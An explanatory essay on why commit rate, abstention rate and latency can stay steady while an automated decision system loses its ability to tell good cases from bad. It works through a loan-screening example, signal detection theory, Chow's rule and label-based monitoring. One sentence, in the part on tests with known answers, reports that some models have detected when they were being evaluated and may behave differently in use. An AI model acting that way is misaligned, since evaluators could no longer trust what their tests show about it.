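# Why commit rate, abstention and latency can miss a fall in AI decision quality

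## What commit rate, abstention, latency and discrimination measure

An automated decision system takes in cases one after another and decides them. Banks use such systems to approve or refuse credit, and payment companies use them to flag fraud. Newer systems built on language models also act on their decisions, for instance by calling another program. The people who run such a system seldom know on the day whether its decisions were right, but they know how many decisions it made, how many cases it declined to decide and how long it took, because the software logs all of this. An operational metric is a quantity that can be read from these logs without knowing whether the decisions were right.

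Operational metrics are good at detecting outages, overloads and broken connections. It is less clear that they detect a loss of discrimination, the statistical term for the ability to tell good cases from bad. A system can lose this ability while every monitored metric stays within its normal range, which is called silent degradation. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found operational performance (latency, throughput, error rates, cost) among the properties operators monitor most often. They warn that a system can remain available and return technically valid responses while its predictions get worse.

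### A screening system in two months

Suppose a system screens applications for loans, grants or jobs. Each application is either sound or faulty, and the system can accept it, reject it or pass it on to a person. The commit rate is the share of applications that the system accepts or rejects. The abstention rate is the share that it passes on; in other systems it also includes cases where the system declines to decide or asks for more information. Latency is the time from receiving an application to giving a decision. The system either decides an application or passes it on, so the commit rate and the abstention rate always add up to 100%, and showing both on a dashboard adds no information.

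In one month 1,000 applications arrive, 500 sound and 500 faulty. The system passes on 100 of them, 50 of each kind, with a median latency of four seconds. It accepts 450 and rejects 450. Reviewers later establish which applications were which:

| Before | Sound | Faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 405 | 45 | 450 |
| Rejected | 45 | 405 | 450 |

Of the 900 decisions, 810 were right. Selective accuracy, meaning accuracy on the cases the system chose to decide, was therefore 90%.

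Six months later, the system receives another 1,000 applications with the same mix of sound and faulty ones. It again abstains on 50 of each, and its median latency is still four seconds.

| After | Sound | Faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 225 | 225 | 450 |
| Rejected | 225 | 225 | 450 |

The row totals are the same in both months, with a commit rate of 90% and an abstention rate of 10%, but the cells differ. Selective accuracy has dropped to 50%, no better than flipping a coin, and the system now accepts five times as many faulty applications as before. The log contains only the totals column. Filling in the cells requires labels, meaning the correct decision for each case, which can be learned from an outcome, from an expert or from the way the case was built.

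Abstentions need labels too, because the abstention rate includes all abstentions, whether or not they were correct. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning over patients' electronic records, measures two kinds of error. Over-commitment is the share of cases requiring abstention on which the system gave a definite verdict. Over-abstention is the share of cases with a definite answer on which the system abstained.

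*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) studies AI agents in credit pipelines, in a system similar to the screening system. A case is undecidable, and should go to a person, if any data source needed for the compliance conclusion failed to respond. In a run of 23,000 cases, 3,582 were undecidable. A single-pass pipeline that ignored missing sources decided 55.1% of these, and adding a layer to judge and recover evidence cut that to 6.5%. The abstention rate reveals neither figure, because a system that abstains on too many easy cases and too few undecidable ones can still have an ordinary overall rate.

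### Hit rate, d′ and criterion

Signal detection theory can quantify what the screening system lost. Psychologists first applied it to perception, such as listeners detecting faint tones, but Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list personnel selection, medical diagnosis and industrial inspection among its later uses. The theory assumes that the evidence in each case can be represented by a single number, and that the decider answers yes when this number exceeds a cut-off called the criterion. Sound applications produce more evidence for acceptance on average than faulty ones, but the two distributions overlap, so some faulty applications exceed the criterion and some sound ones fall below it.

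The hit rate H is the share of sound applications that the system accepts. The false-alarm rate F is the share of faulty ones that it accepts. Among the decided cases, H was 405/450 = 0.90 in the earlier month and F was 45/450 = 0.10; in the later month both were 0.50. Two formulas turn these rates into a measure of discrimination, d′ ("d-prime"), and a measure of where the criterion lies, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

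c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z(p) gives the point on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of the area under the curve lies. Half the area lies below the mean, so z(0.5) = 0. Nine tenths lies below 1.28, so z(0.9) ≈ 1.28, and by symmetry z(0.1) ≈ −1.28. For the screening system, d′ was therefore about 2.56 before and is 0 after. The average sound application was about two and a half standard deviations above the average faulty one, and now the two distributions coincide.

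A positive criterion c means that the system requires more evidence before accepting, and a negative c means that it accepts readily. Here c is 0 in both months, so the system leans neither way, and even an operator who could track c would have seen no sign of a problem.

The value 2.56 assumes that both distributions are normal and have equal spread. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal-spread assumption as particularly doubtful, and it can't be tested with yes-or-no decisions alone. The calculation also leaves out the 100 applications that the system passed on. If the evidence for these lies between two cut-offs, the same counts imply a d′ of about 2.2. The later value is 0 under both calculations.

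When the system produces a graded score, analysts often prefer the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case (here a sound application) scores above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Hanley and McNeil (1982) stress in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* that this interpretation holds whatever the shape of the two score distributions. Under the normal model, a d′ of 2.56 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.965.

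Plain accuracy would have shown the collapse in this example just as well, but it combines discrimination and criterion in one number. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a benchmark on when a language model should call an external tool. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, have almost the same balanced accuracy (the mean of their accuracy on cases that need the tool and cases that don't), at 0.65 and 0.64. The gemma model rarely calls the tool, even when it should, while Phi calls it on most examples, including many where it should not. The two models tell the cases apart about equally well but need opposite corrections.

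Abstention can also differ widely between systems with nearly equal discrimination, the reverse of the screening example. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested language-model agents on tasks they should carry out and tasks they should leave alone, and counted abstaining on the second kind as a hit. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a d′ of 1.78 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had a d′ of 1.73, but their criteria were 0.47 and 0.01, where a higher value means a stronger lean toward acting. These values imply that GPT-5.5 abstained on roughly 66% of the tasks it should have left alone and 9% of the others, while Opus 4.7 abstained on 80% and 19%. With an even mix of tasks, their overall abstention rates would be about 37% and 50%, but the higher rate would not be a sign of better or worse judgement.

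### Three changes that people call degradation

When someone reports that a system has degraded, any of three things may have happened. Its discrimination, or ability to tell cases apart, may have fallen. Its criterion may have shifted, so that it requires more or less evidence for a particular decision but discriminates as well as before. Or the mix of cases may have changed while the system treats each kind of case as it did before.

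Confusing a change of criterion with a loss of sensitivity leads to the wrong fix. Factory quality-control inspectors tend to catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, which looks like a loss of sensitivity from fatigue. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the decline usually comes from a change of criterion, and that the remedies based on this finding would fail if the inspectors had lost sensitivity.

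The screening system has three possible responses, so its criterion consists of two cut-offs. It accepts applications above the upper cut-off, rejects those below the lower one and abstains on those in between. Moving the cut-offs together makes the system stricter or more lenient, while moving them apart makes it abstain more often. The table shows each case for 1,000 applications under the normal model, with counts rounded to the nearest ten. In the last row, 700 of the applications are sound, compared with 500 in every other row.

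| Change | Accepted | Rejected | Passed on | Commit rate | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 450 | 100 | 90% | 90% |
| Discrimination lost, totals as in the example | 450 | 450 | 100 | 90% | 50% |
| Both cut-offs up by half a standard deviation | 340 | 560 | 100 | 90% | 87% |
| Gap between cut-offs doubled | 400 | 400 | 200 | 80% | 93% |
| More sound applications | 590 | 310 | 100 | 90% | 90% |

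Only the wider gap between the cut-offs changes the commit rate. An alarm set on that rate would go off for the change that raised selective accuracy to 93%, but not for the one that cut it to 50%. Stricter acceptance and better applicants both change the acceptance share, so an operator who also tracks that share would notice a shift, but couldn't tell from the share alone whether the system or the applicants had changed.

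These results depend on this particular design. The changed mix does not affect the commit rate because the system abstains on sound and faulty applications equally often. If more borderline applications arrived, more would fall between the cut-offs, and the commit rate would drop even though the system had not changed. A system that only chooses whether or not to act has a single cut-off, so any shift in that cut-off directly changes the commit rate. A loss of discrimination can leave the commit rate unchanged, but only for certain combinations of cut-offs and score distributions.

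Engineers usually classify "drift" by what has changed in the world. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, distinguishes three types. Two are changes in the mix of cases: covariate drift changes the features of incoming cases, and prior probability shift changes the proportions of the outcomes. In the third, real concept drift, the same features come to call for a different decision. Concept drift is the most likely to destroy discrimination outright, because the system keeps using evidence that no longer bears on the answer. It is also the type that Solozobov describes as unobservable without outcome labels.

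### Why operators rely on logs

Computing d′ requires labels, and in most deployments they don't arrive soon enough to compute it daily. Solozobov calls the interval between a decision and the arrival of its label the "blind period". It lasts days or weeks for card fraud, where customers first have to report the charge, and months or years for some clinical outcomes. Some labels never arrive. For example, a lender who refuses an applicant does not find out whether that person would have repaid.

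Expert review can fill part of the gap, but it is expensive. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops on monitoring in 2025. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which reports the results, lists money, computing resources and qualified staff among the barriers, along with the difficulty of scaling up human review as fast as organisations roll out new systems. Logs cost almost nothing by comparison, cover every case and are available within seconds.

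Rao and colleagues also distinguish operational monitoring, which checks whether a system maintains consistent service across its infrastructure, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether it continues to work as intended. Latency is an operational metric. Commit and abstention rates only count outputs, but they are harder to classify because those outputs are the system's decisions and so look like evidence of how well it works. According to Naveed and colleagues, operators can observe any shift in a model's outputs without labels, but the shift does not by itself establish that performance has got worse.

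## Three views on how to monitor a deployed decision system

The operator of a decision system must choose how far to rely on its logs and what other monitoring to pay for. Some builders and researchers start from operational metrics, which are immediate and cheap to collect. Others try to estimate accuracy from the system's outputs without waiting for labels. A third group holds that only a comparison with correct answers measures decision quality, so operators must pay for labels. Few practitioners hold just one of these views, and much of the disagreement is about what an operator may conclude when every number on the dashboard looks normal.

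### Start with operational metrics

The case for operational metrics rests on speed and coverage. The operator of the screening system can see within minutes that latency has tripled, or that the system has begun to abstain on half its applications. The logs cover every case, so there is no risk of an unrepresentative sample. Operational metrics also apply to most parts of a deployed system. A review by Naveed and colleagues divides such a system into five layers: data preparation, the model, any agent built on it, the servers and the surrounding business application. Operators can measure operational performance in four of these layers, whereas every other property in the review belongs to only one.

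Many faults change the commit rate, abstention rate or latency. If a credit bureau's data feed breaks, applications reach the screening system with fields missing, the system passes more of them to human reviewers, and the abstention rate jumps the same morning. An alarm on that rate would expose the problem long before reviewers worked out which decisions were wrong.

Solozobov argues more broadly for signals from day-to-day operations, such as the rates of manual review, declined cases, complaints and overrides (decisions that staff reverse). A rise in manual review may mean that staff are losing trust in the model, and a rise in complaints may mean that wrong decisions are reaching customers. In a table of what each kind of signal can detect, Solozobov rates these signals "moderate" for real concept drift, and rates monitoring of the inputs or the distribution of the model's scores "none".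 Operational signals rate higher because people who deal with the decisions can react to mistakes that leave no trace in the inputs.

These ratings are Solozobov's own judgement. The accompanying experiment covered three of the seven signal categories and left out operational signals. The operational category also combines overrides, which are a rough label because a person looked at the decision and thought it wrong, with the decline rate, which only counts what the system did. The "moderate" rating may therefore reflect overrides and complaints more than commit and abstention rates. According to Solozobov, operational signals also lag the underlying change by days or weeks, so logs lose much of the speed that made them attractive, and the signals respond to changes in policy, season and staffing as well as to the model.

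A case from practice supports a weaker version of the view. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a decision pipeline that had to answer within 100 to 150 milliseconds. Under heavy load, the services that looked up extra information slowed down, and a timeout switched the pipeline to a simpler model working from partial inputs. Latency stayed within its target and the technical error rate stayed low, but the decisions became more generic and occasionally wrong. Pandey presents this as a failure of service metrics, yet detecting it required comparing one such metric, spikes in the slowest 5% of response times, with rates of conversion, acceptance and override. The log therefore contained a clue, although an alarm on the latency target would not have gone off. Pandey gives no counts, so the case can't show how common such clues are.

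Naveed and colleagues cite the monitoring vendor Sentry, which reports use by more than 600 engineers at Anthropic and 20–30% faster resolution of incidents. Faster repair is useful, but the speed figure covers only incidents that somebody noticed. The review also qualifies the claim that operational monitoring takes little effort. Metrics are easy to compute, but someone has to investigate each alarm, and practitioners still complain of false and badly prioritised ones. Making monitors more sensitive often adds to that work without improving the response.

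### Estimate quality without labels

Advocates of label-free estimation agree that operators can't wait for outcomes, but they want to estimate accuracy itself, or at least to have an alarm that goes off for harmful changes but not harmless ones.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, look for a quantity that they can compute without labels and that changes if, and only if, the model has deteriorated. They propose measuring disagreement between models that explain the training data about equally well. Such models agree on familiar cases because the training data largely determines the answer. It doesn't do so for unfamiliar cases, so the models diverge and the deployed model's answer becomes less reliable.

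The researchers tested the disagreement monitor on hospital records, using a model that predicts death within 14 days. The patient data had changed enough since 2017 to set off monitors that measure the statistical distance between old and new cases, but the model's performance had hardly dropped. The disagreement monitor raised no alarm, so an operator using it would have avoided years of false alarms. The researchers then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added growing numbers of patients over 85 to the test data. Performance fell, and the monitor detected the fall more often as the share of older patients grew.

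Nguyen and colleagues state that the method works only when the deterioration comes from a shift in the features of the incoming cases. The test with older patients met that condition by design. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods that estimate performance without current labels usually rely on a similar assumption, that the mix of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and correct outcomes stays the same.

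Methods for language models estimate accuracy from the model's confidence or the consistency of its answers. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) uses how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. A simple estimator fitted on two well-chosen benchmarks often also worked in eight subject areas that were not used to fit it. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) is more ambitious and aims to predict how well an unfamiliar model performs on a whole set of unlabelled cases, efficiently and without modifying the model.

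Consistency checks can prove an error without any label, because two opposite answers to the same question can't both be right. In another of Pandey's cases, a service that decided who could access which resource received requests through two channels, one using structured fields and the other ordinary language. It gave different decisions on the same request depending on the channel. Each channel looked acceptable by itself, and engineers exposed the fault by sending matched pairs of requests. Agreement is much weaker evidence that a decision is right, because two models trained on the same biased data, or one model asked twice, can repeat the same mistake.

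Results on repeated answers are mixed. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested a range of unsupervised methods, including semantic entropy, on the models Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2. Semantic entropy groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how widely they scatter. All of the methods performed close to chance on long answers. Estimates of quality are also hard to check when answers are open-ended. For live traffic, where no correct answers exist, *Entropy Sentinel* uses another language model's scores as its standard of quality, so success there means agreement with those scores.

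### Pay for correct answers

People who insist on labels argue that every substitute relies on an assumed link to correctness, and that this link can fail just when the system does. Suppose the rules for the grants change overnight, so that some applications that were sound yesterday are faulty today. If the same applications arrive, the screening system makes the same decisions with the same confidence. Only the labels differ from the day before, so no calculation on the system's inputs and outputs can reveal the change.

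Solozobov accepts this argument, although the paper's purpose is to build a monitoring scheme from unlabelled signals. Solozobov writes that no combination of these signals can detect drift that preserves both the inputs and the model's confidence, and calls for periodic checks against true outcomes. Naveed and colleagues reach a similar position from their survey of practice. They observe that indirect measures make continuous monitoring possible but limit what anyone can conclude from it, since a stable distribution does not guarantee that a model is still correct.

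According to Rao and colleagues, participants in the US government workshops named the "streetlight effect" as a major challenge. The term refers to searching where data is easy to get instead of where the answer is likely to be. Commit rate and latency are examples of data that is very easy to get.

Labels still cost money, so the more practical advocates of labelling concentrate on choosing which cases to label. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Lopez de Haro (2026), of Amazon, writes that even small drops in accuracy can have "costly or unsafe consequences if left undetected", and considers how best to use a fixed labelling budget. A random sample is a poor choice when errors are rare. If one decision in 200 is wrong, 400 random labels will turn up two errors on average. If the error rate doubles, they will turn up four on average.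 But four or more errors will also turn up about one time in seven when the error rate hasn't changed, so the operator learns little from finding them. Lopez de Haro instead divides the cases into groups, samples the groups at different rates and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

An operator can also avoid waiting for outcomes by running a known-answer test, which uses cases whose correct decision is known in advance. A tester might write 100 sound applications and 100 faulty ones, put them through the screening system and fill in every cell of the table from the first section the same day. But good test material is scarce. Workshop participants complained to Rao and colleagues of a "lack of high-quality ground truth datasets for performance measurement". One attendee said that either monitoring becomes cheap enough to be practical or companies become willing to pay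 more for it.

### How practitioners combine the three

Most published approaches use labels, meaning known correct outcomes, for only some cases or for none. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), an earlier review, found that nearly half of the studies it covered needed no labels. Others needed labels for some cases, and studies that needed a label for every case were less common.

The methods called "label-free" do without labels only for live cases. The disagreement monitor starts from a model trained on labelled cases, and the entropy estimator learns from benchmarks with known answers. A labelling programme can also use unlabelled signals to choose its cases. Naveed and colleagues recommend that operators prioritise uncertain cases, high-risk decisions and cases on which monitors disagree. They also recommend comparing a selection of flagged cases with later outcomes or expert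 review, along with a selection of unflagged cases, which are the only ones that can show what a monitor misses.

One statistical technique combines cheap and expensive judgements in a single estimate. *PRECISE* (2026) uses it, under the name prediction-powered inference, to evaluate ranking systems. A model judges a large number of cases, people label a small number, and the small set serves to measure the model's bias:

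estimated accuracy = accuracy by the model's judgement on the large set + (accuracy by human labels − accuracy by the model's judgement, both on the small set)

Suppose a language model marks 94% of 100,000 decisions as correct. On another 400 decisions, it marks 93% as correct, but human reviewers mark only 85%. The model's rate is eight percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for the large set is 86%. The method assumes that both sets are random samples from the same population. An operator who reuses last year's 400 human labels therefore corrects for last year's bias, and needs new human labels to learn whether the bias has changed.

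Even operators who combine all three approaches have to decide what their experts should work on next and how much a month without alarms should reassure them.

### The questions on which they part

Published evidence does not settle these choices. The review by Naveed and colleagues includes 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report an offline or controlled one, and nine report a test in live production. The evidence is weakest for generative AI, where 33 of 50 sources are tool websites. Four narrower questions are easier to test.

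**Do commit and abstention rates respond when a system loses discrimination?** Someone who relies on these rates expects a system that can no longer tell cases apart to abstain on more of them. The screening example in the first section was invented so that this did not happen, so it can't show what real systems do. If the rates usually respond, an alarm on them gives protection for very little effort. Otherwise, a steady rate is no reason to postpone a check that takes more work.

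Latency may rise or fall when decision quality falls. A system may take longer over harder cases, especially if it is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it decides. But a system can also get worse because it has started taking shortcuts, as in Pandey's pipeline, and then a faster answer would be the warning. To set a latency alarm, an operator needs to know which direction to watch and whether the change is large enough to stand out from the ordinary variation caused by load.

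**Can unlabelled outputs reveal a fall in decision quality?** Advocates and critics of label-free methods agree that these methods depend on assumptions. They disagree about how often real failures satisfy those assumptions, and about whether an operator could tell when one does not. Current practice offers little guidance. Naveed and colleagues found that only two of 94 sources monitor concept drift, the type of change most likely to defeat these methods.

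**Can tests with known answers be representative and affordable?** Cases written in advance may be easier than live ones, or may go out of date. Rao and colleagues also note that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use. The cost depends on how small a fall in quality the operator needs to catch and how soon, because these determine how many cases a test must contain and how often the operator must run it.

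## How commit and abstention rates can hold while discrimination is lost

A small mathematical model of the screening system shows when a loss of discrimination raises the abstention rate and when it doesn't.

### A model with two thresholds

Suppose each application gives the system a single number x, the evidence for accepting it. Sound and faulty applications are equally common. Within each group, x is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and its mean is +μ for sound applications and −μ for faulty ones. The system accepts an application when x is above the threshold θ and rejects it when x is below the threshold −θ, so it commits whenever |x| exceeds θ.

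The system accepts a sound application, correctly, with probability Φ((μ−θ)/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below z. It wrongly rejects a sound application with probability Φ((−μ−θ)/σ). Faulty applications are the mirror image, so the same two probabilities describe right and wrong decisions for both kinds:

commit rate = Φ((μ−θ)/σ) + Φ((−μ−θ)/σ)

selective accuracy = Φ((μ−θ)/σ) ÷ commit rate

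With μ = 1, σ = 1 and θ = 0.3, the two terms are Φ(0.7) = 0.758 and Φ(−1.3) = 0.097. The system commits on 85.5% of applications, abstains on 14.5%, and gets 88.7% of the decisions it commits to right. The means are two standard deviations apart, so d′ is 2.

### Three ways to lose the signal

The evidence in this model is the sum of noise and a signal, which is +1 for a sound application and −1 for a faulty one. The signal and the noise each have a variance of 1, so the evidence has a variance of 2. The signal can disappear in several ways, and each affects the abstention rate differently.

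A data supplier might start filling the field that used to separate good applicants from bad with the same default value for everyone. Only the noise is left, so x clusters around zero and more applications fall between the thresholds. Alternatively, the field might contain values that vary as much as before but are unrelated to the applicant, so noise replaces the signal and the total variance is still 2. Or a faulty database join might attach each application to another randomly chosen applicant's file, which is genuine and contains strong evidence, but about the wrong person.

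| Condition | Total variance | Commit rate | Abstention rate | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 2 | 85.5% | 14.5% | 88.7% |
| Signal gone, noise unchanged | 1 | 76.4% | 23.6% | 50% |
| Noise in place of the signal | 2 | 83.2% | 16.8% | 50% |
| Files attached to the wrong applicants | 2 | 85.5% | 14.5% | 50% |

Out of 1,000 applications a month, the system normally passes on about 145, with a standard deviation of about 11. A rise to 236 would be obvious on a dashboard. A rise to 168 is only about two standard deviations, and an operator could easily attribute it to a busy month. The mixed-up files don't change the number at all, because the system receives the same collection of x values as before. The share of applications it accepts also stays at 42.7%.

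In each case the abstention rate depends on how strong the evidence appears, meaning how far x lies from zero, and not on whether the evidence is true. Strong noise can even lower the rate. If pure noise with a spread of 2 replaced all the evidence, the abstention rate would fall to 11.9%, and the operator might think the system had become more confident. If a software update reversed the sign of x, the abstention rate would stay at 14.5%, but only 11.3% of the system's decisions would be right.

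Partial losses are even harder to interpret. If the signal shrinks to half its size and noise makes up the missing variance, selective accuracy falls from 88.7% to 67.3% and the abstention rate rises to 16.7%. If the signal disappears entirely, accuracy falls to 50%, but the abstention rate rises only to 16.8%. An operator who noticed the rise could not tell whether the signal was partly or completely lost. When files are mixed up, accuracy falls in proportion to the share of files affected, while the abstention rate does not change.

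These figures depend on how good the system was to begin with, and a better system's failure would be easier to detect. With μ = 2, the system would get 98.9% of its decisions right and abstain on 3.4% of applications. Replacing its signal with noise of the same variance would roughly triple the abstention rate, to 10.7%. Only mixing up the files leaves the commit and abstention rates unchanged for all values of μ, σ and θ.

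Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, ran a similar exercise on a small language model's recorded answers, moving its abstentions to other questions while holding the totals fixed. The overall abstention rate showed a change in 10% of trials, while measures that compared answers question by question showed one in 95% to 99%.

### Chow's rule and the price of abstaining

Theory gives good reason to expect a system to abstain when it lacks the information to decide. C. K. Chow derived the best rule for abstaining in 1957 and returned to the tradeoff between errors and abstentions in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In this literature, "rejecting" a case means abstaining on it, not refusing an application.

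Let the penalty be 1 for a wrong decision and c for an abstention, where c is less than a half. Let p be the probability that the more likely decision is right. The average penalty for deciding is then 1 − p, so the system should decide when 1 − p is less than c and abstain when it is more. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, a system with c = 0.2 has to know only whether p exceeds 0.8, not whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

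In the screening model, the probability that an application with evidence x is sound is 1/(1 + e^(−2μx/σ²)). At x = 0.3, this is 64.6%. Chow's rule therefore gives a threshold of 0.3 for an office where passing an application on is about 35% as bad as a wrong decision.

If the signal disappears, every application has a true 50% probability of being sound, so the expected loss is 0.5 from deciding and still 0.35 from abstaining. Chow's rule, applied to the true probabilities, would abstain on every application, and an alarm on the abstention rate would catch the jump to 100%. The deployed system's abstention rate doesn't jump, because the system still turns evidence into probabilities with a formula fitted to the old data. It gives an application with x = 2 a 98% probability of being sound when the true probability is 50%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*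 (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and abstentions once the estimated probabilities contain errors. Losing the signal while keeping the old formula is an extreme case of this.

Chow's rule sets a threshold for a given cost, but an operator may prefer to choose from the whole range of thresholds. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define coverage as the average share of cases that the system decides, which is the commit rate under another name, and risk as the average loss on those cases. Raising θ in the screening model gives up coverage and gains selective accuracy:

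| θ | Commit rate (coverage) | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 84.1% |
| 0.3 | 85.5% | 88.7% |
| 0.6 | 71.0% | 92.3% |
| 1.0 | 52.3% | 95.6% |
| 1.5 | 31.5% | 98.0% |

Once the files are mixed up, the commit rates in this table stay the same, but every accuracy becomes 50%. An operator who responded to complaints by raising θ would send much more work to human reviewers without improving the remaining decisions.

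The gains in the table assume that confidence ranks cases by their chance of being right. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) calls departures from this order ranking error, and compares real systems with an ideal one that abstains on its own mistakes first. If a system is right on 84.1% of all cases and abstains on 14.5% of them, this ideal ordering could give it 98.4% selective accuracy. The screening model reaches 88.7%, which is the best possible with overlapping evidence. If it abstained on cases at random, it would stay at 84.1%. A system can therefore become worse at telling which of its decisions are doubtful while still judging the cases themselves as well as before, and this smaller fall doesn't show in the abstention rate either.

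Recalibration rarely restores lost discrimination. It adjusts confidence scores so that, for example, decisions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. But Rabanser and Papernot show that the usual methods stretch or compress the scores and rarely change their order. If the order is wrong, the system still abstains on the wrong cases.

Stricter rules for abstaining still rely on a stable world. El-Yaniv and Wiener analyse a system that decides a case only when every rule consistent with its training data gives the same answer. It makes no errors, provided the true rule is among the candidate rules and the labels contain no noise. If the true rule later changes, the guarantee no longer holds, but the system keeps deciding the same cases.

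Plotting coverage against selective accuracy would expose any of these failures, but it requires labels, including for the cases on which the system abstains, and developers do not always have them. *Split the Labor* (2026) describes a running system that gives no determination when no label has evidence with a combined weight of at least 1.0. The evaluation data exclude every case whose correct answer is "no determinable reason", so the paper reports no such curve and makes no quantitative claim about what abstaining achieves.

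Selective accuracy also leaves out what happens to the undecided cases. Abasıkeleş-Turgut (2026), in *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions*, simulated cars that receive reports of road hazards from other cars, some of which lie. Each car adds up the reports, weighted by trust in the senders, and decides whether the hazard is real only if the balance of evidence reaches a threshold. The share of wrong firm decisions was 4.7%, compared with 7.2% with the threshold set to zero. But when cars that were still unsure kept to their route, they missed 137 hazards per 1,000 encounters, compared with 100 for cars that had to decide. Letting the unsure cars act on their best guess at the last moment reduced this to 96.

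### Designs that hold the rates fixed

In the screening model, the thresholds are fixed and the rates can change. In many deployed systems, usually for good practical reasons, designers instead fix the rate and let the thresholds change. This removes any warning that a change in the rate might have given.

The simplest case is a system that must always answer, so its commit rate is always 100%. Abasıkeleş-Turgut found that published schemes for judging hazard reports all force a decision, and that one of them explicitly treats an undecided case as unacceptable. In the simulations, a scheme called HTEMD never abstained, and it got 3.8% of its decisions wrong when no car sent false reports. That share rose to 41.3% when a quarter of the cars sent false reports continuously and also gave false ratings of one another, and to 71.5% when 40% of cars did so.

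Other systems have a quota for abstentions. If three reviewers can handle 145 applications a month, the operator wants the system to refer about 145 to them. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi, 2019) studies systems limited by how fast people can process abstentions. Its method estimates from labelled examples how likely each answer is, then uses unlabelled cases to set the threshold so that abstentions stay within the quota.

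Repeating the second step every month hides the one failure in the screening model that was easy to see. When the signal disappears and the noise stays the same, abstentions would rise to 23.6% without the monthly adjustment. The adjustment lowers θ from 0.30 to 0.18, which returns the abstention rate to 14.5%. The failure then shows in the threshold instead of the rate, so an operator with a quota should log the threshold too, although neither changes when files are mixed up.

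Banks adjust thresholds in a similar way when they look for payment fraud. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) trained a program to choose the alert threshold and judged it partly by how rarely it produced too many or too few alerts. The program had 607 over-alerts and under-alerts in October, compared with 727 for the best fixed threshold. An even workload helps staff, but when the threshold policy keeps the number of alerts steady, that number provides little information about the fraud model.

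Resetting a threshold from recent scores is also risky when someone is trying to deceive the system. Abasıkeleş-Turgut tested a rule for expelling untrustworthy cars that recalculated its threshold each round from the distribution of trust scores. The untrustworthy cars lowered the whole distribution, which lowered the threshold until it was below their own scores. In the worst case, the F1 score, which combines the share of untrustworthy cars caught with the share of expulsions that were justified, was 0.077, compared with 0.716 for a fixed threshold.

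A fixed alert budget has much the same effect as a quota. Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026), in *PixSim*, simulated Pix, Brazil's instant-payment network, where a settled transfer is final. In their simulation a model scores each transfer for fraud. One policy blocks the highest scores outright and sends the next highest to a team of analysts, up to an hourly cap. If no analyst reaches a transfer within 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, the payment goes through. The researchers then added more and more noise to the fraud scores:

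| AUC of the fraud score | Share of alerts that were fraud | Alerts that expired unreviewed | Victims' money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 (no added noise) | 6.3% | 1.9% | 12% |
| 0.90 | 2.5% | 1.3% | 20% |
| 0.87 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 31% |
| 0.82 | 0.8% | 0.7% | 57% |

The queue looked slightly healthier at each step, while the share of money lost rose nearly fivefold. Wrongly refused transfers also rose, from about 400 to nearly 2,000 over 20 days, but the simulated network handles more than a million transfers a day. Zeimarani and colleagues also tested a policy that sends a share of each hour's scores to the analysts and reduces that share as the queue grows. Over the same range of AUC, unreviewed alerts under this policy fell from 3.9% to 0.4% and losses rose from 22% to 62%.

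Rescaling the scores can hold the rates steady without anyone setting a quota. Engineers often rescale a model's output to a constant spread so that one threshold works for different models or periods. In the screening model, stretching the leftover noise until its variance is 2 again lowers abstentions from 23.6% to 16.8%, which turns the visible failure into the nearly invisible one. *Scoring Aave Accounts for Creditworthiness* (2022) goes further and matches the whole distribution. It converts predictions about borrowers on Aave, a cryptocurrency lending service, into scores between 300 and 1,000 whose distribution imitates that of the FICO credit score. If a lender repeated this conversion for each new batch of applicants, the share above any given score would stay constant even if the predictions had become random.

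### Faults that do move the rates

The rates can still be useful. Several common faults shift them when the thresholds stay fixed, and some of these faults also reduce decision quality.

Thin evidence is the clearest example, provided the system treats missing information as a reason for doubt. In the hazard-report system, n agreeing reports of equal weight w give a balance of evidence of 1 − (1 − w)ⁿ. A car with a threshold of 0.1 can decide on one report of weight 0.1 but needs three of weight 0.05. Reports lose weight with age and with the sender's distance from the hazard, so stale or distant reports lead to more abstentions. Sparse traffic does too. With 150 vehicles on the simulated roads, cars were still unsure in 5.4% of encounters, compared with 1.8% with 300 vehicles. The system also counts contradictory reports as ignorance, so disagreement between sources tends to raise the abstention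 rate.

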